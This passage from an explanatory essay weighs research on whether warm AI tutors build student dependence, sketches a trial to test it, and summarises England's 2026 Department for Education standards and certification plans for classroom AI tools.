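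It is hard to say how far this applies to tutors. A student who uses a tutor twice a week for algebra has much less opportunity to become attached than someone who talks to a chatbot every day. But keeping to schoolwork may not fully protect students, because among Fang and colleagues' heavy users, impersonal conversation was associated with greater dependence. Perhaps these users had come to rely on the chatbot for practical help and everyday decisions, which a questionnaire might not clearly distinguish from emotional need.

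Two findings from tutoring research suggest that strong attachment may be uncommon. Some of the students who chatted with a supposed AI tutor doubted that it could really care about them. Fischer and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which students' interest in language tasks with an AI partner fell sharply after the first encounter. But averages are little reassurance about the few students who do become attached, and a lonely student could be among the first. A school would need to look for those students individually, because a survey of the whole class could easily miss them.

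If a warm manner increases emotional dependence, it could do so without affecting test scores. Maya might do all her own algebra, improve steadily, and still prefer telling the tutor about a bad day to telling a friend. Her teacher would have no reason to suspect this from her scores.

### The case for a trusted tutor

A student who trusts her tutor might also become more independent. Good teachers use trust to persuade a nervous student to try the next problem alone. Maya is unlikely to put the hints away when a tutor she dislikes tells her to.

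Some evidence suggests that a tutor can leave students with better habits, though not because they liked it. In the Swiss robotics course, students with the questioning tutor and students with the prompt-refining tutor made similar kinds of requests during the third lab session. The groups differed only in the later project, when everyone had an ordinary chatbot. Eight of the 23 students who had used the prompt-refining tutor mostly sent vague requests for help with errors, compared with 2 of the 29 who had used the questioning tutor. The prompt-refining group also asked for fewer explanations. Brender and colleagues interpret both differences as a lasting benefit of the questions.

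The study's data cover only students who chose to use the project chatbot. A student who had learned to manage without it would not appear, so the study is better evidence of how students use AI than of whether they need it. Students also rated the questioning tutor lower, so affection for the tutor is unlikely to explain the better habits.

Good habits don't always last, either. In an earlier experiment, Brender and colleagues used an interface that made students structure their requests. The requests improved while students used it but not after the researchers removed the constraints. They add that students resist restrictive tools even when they see the benefit, and may look for ways around them. Rapport could help, because a student may accept "try the first step yourself" from a tutor she likes but turn to a search engine if another tutor says it. This would be a good reason to make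 a strict tutor warm, but it is still a conjecture.

*Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* (2026), a study of AI-supported mentoring for socioeconomically disadvantaged students, also gives some support to the opposing case. The programme barred the AI from giving answers and had it focus on strategy and reflection. The researchers conclude that AI used in this way can help students manage their own learning. They credit the rules and human oversight more than the model itself, and call for longer follow-up and for research on how the AI's feedback style affects whether gains last.

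Most of these studies varied access to a tutor or the kind of help it gave. To find out whether rapport causes dependence, researchers would have to vary warmth, keep the help the same, and then take the tutor away. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* reports an audit of 88 studies of LLM tutors, of which 77 evaluated the quality of the teaching but only 34 measured any later outcome for the learner or the task. There was even less evidence on transfer and delayed retention.

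A trial could give one group of students a warm version of a tutor and another group a neutral version for six weeks, with the same hints and the same rule about answers, while a third group had no AI. For the next two weeks, nobody would have a tutor. The researchers could then compare all three groups on an unaided test and record how long students kept trying when they got stuck. They could also ask the first two groups what they missed. Missing explanations of mistakes is different from missing someone to talk to, and the warm version might increase only one of these.

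### Rules for classroom AI in England

Governments have not waited for such a trial. The Department for Education's *Generative AI*, first published in January 2025, sets product safety standards for AI in English schools and colleges, mainly for developers and suppliers. The current version, from 19 January 2026, adds sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation. Chantler-Hicks reports in *AI used in schools should detect signs of learner distress* that the education secretary, Bridget Phillipson, wanted "to get ahead of emerging harms".

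To limit reliance in study, the department expects products to start with hints and ask the student to attempt a step. By default, they should not give final answers or complete worked examples, and they should show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. They should also report to teachers how often students ask the system to do their thinking, which the department calls cognitive offloading. GPT Base would fail these standards, while GPT Tutor would meet the main ones. The Berlin tutor might also fall short if it explained the text on request without first asking students what they understood, although its students learned more than those who only read.

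The standards on emotional reliance are stricter than a general warning against companionship. Products should:

- avoid names, avatars and statements such as "I think" that suggest a person, except in short, clearly marked role-play, for example in language practice
- avoid drawing students into conversations about personal or emotional matters, and avoid trying to form personal relationships with them
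- remind students that AI cannot replace human relationships
- have time limits that students cannot bypass, though a teacher can override them
- alert the school's safeguarding lead to patterns that suggest emotional dependence

Warning signs include repeated greetings, reluctance to end a session, and talk about feelings or family. A separate section on manipulation rules out flattery (e.g. "That's a brilliant idea - you should do it!"), using guilt or fear to motivate students, and designing conversations to prolong use for engagement or revenue.

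Many of the features researchers have tested would violate these standards. Herman the Bug has a name and a personality, the friendly French-teaching robot talked about itself and asked about hobbies, and the avatar in Hong Kong copied a real instructor's face and voice. Most of the warm reply to Maya would be allowed. It thanks her for showing her working and tells her that the mistake is common, but it claims no feelings and asks nothing about her life. Only "Let's write the equation again" might raise an objection, since it implies that the tutor is a partner in the work. The standards therefore allow polite, encouraging corrections but exclude most of what would make a tutor seem like a friend.

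Under the monitoring rule, products should report each student's level of personal and emotional engagement to teachers, without directly disclosing what the student wrote. Students who know this may be less willing to tell the tutor that they are upset, and perhaps even that they are confused. If so, the rule would weaken one of the better arguments for a tutor that students trust. The time limits should matter less in ordinary lessons, because students in the Khanmigo trial practised for only about half an hour a week.

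The standards are guidance, but some of their content may soon have more force. In November 2026, the department set out plans for a certification scheme for educational technology. *Ed tech certification scheme* (Lucas, 2026) says the government will run the scheme and could make participation a legal requirement if too few companies join. *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (Tes, 2026) reports that the proposals cover AI tutoring tools.

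Developers may find the boundaries of the standards hard to judge. The University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* asked the public to imagine products that meet the standards, break them or fall in between, to help people understand the standards and take part in the consultation. Maya's "let's" could have been a borderline case.

The political position is also unsettled. A week after the department published its plans, Tes published *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister* (2026). The minister was Paul Waugh, whose responsibilities include AI in education. Most LLM tutors are chatbots of some kind, so schools will need to know which ones he meant. They also won't be able to use certification to find out which tutors teach well. Lucas reports that it will focus on whether products meet safety requirements, and a tutor could meet them all and still teach Maya very little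 algebra.
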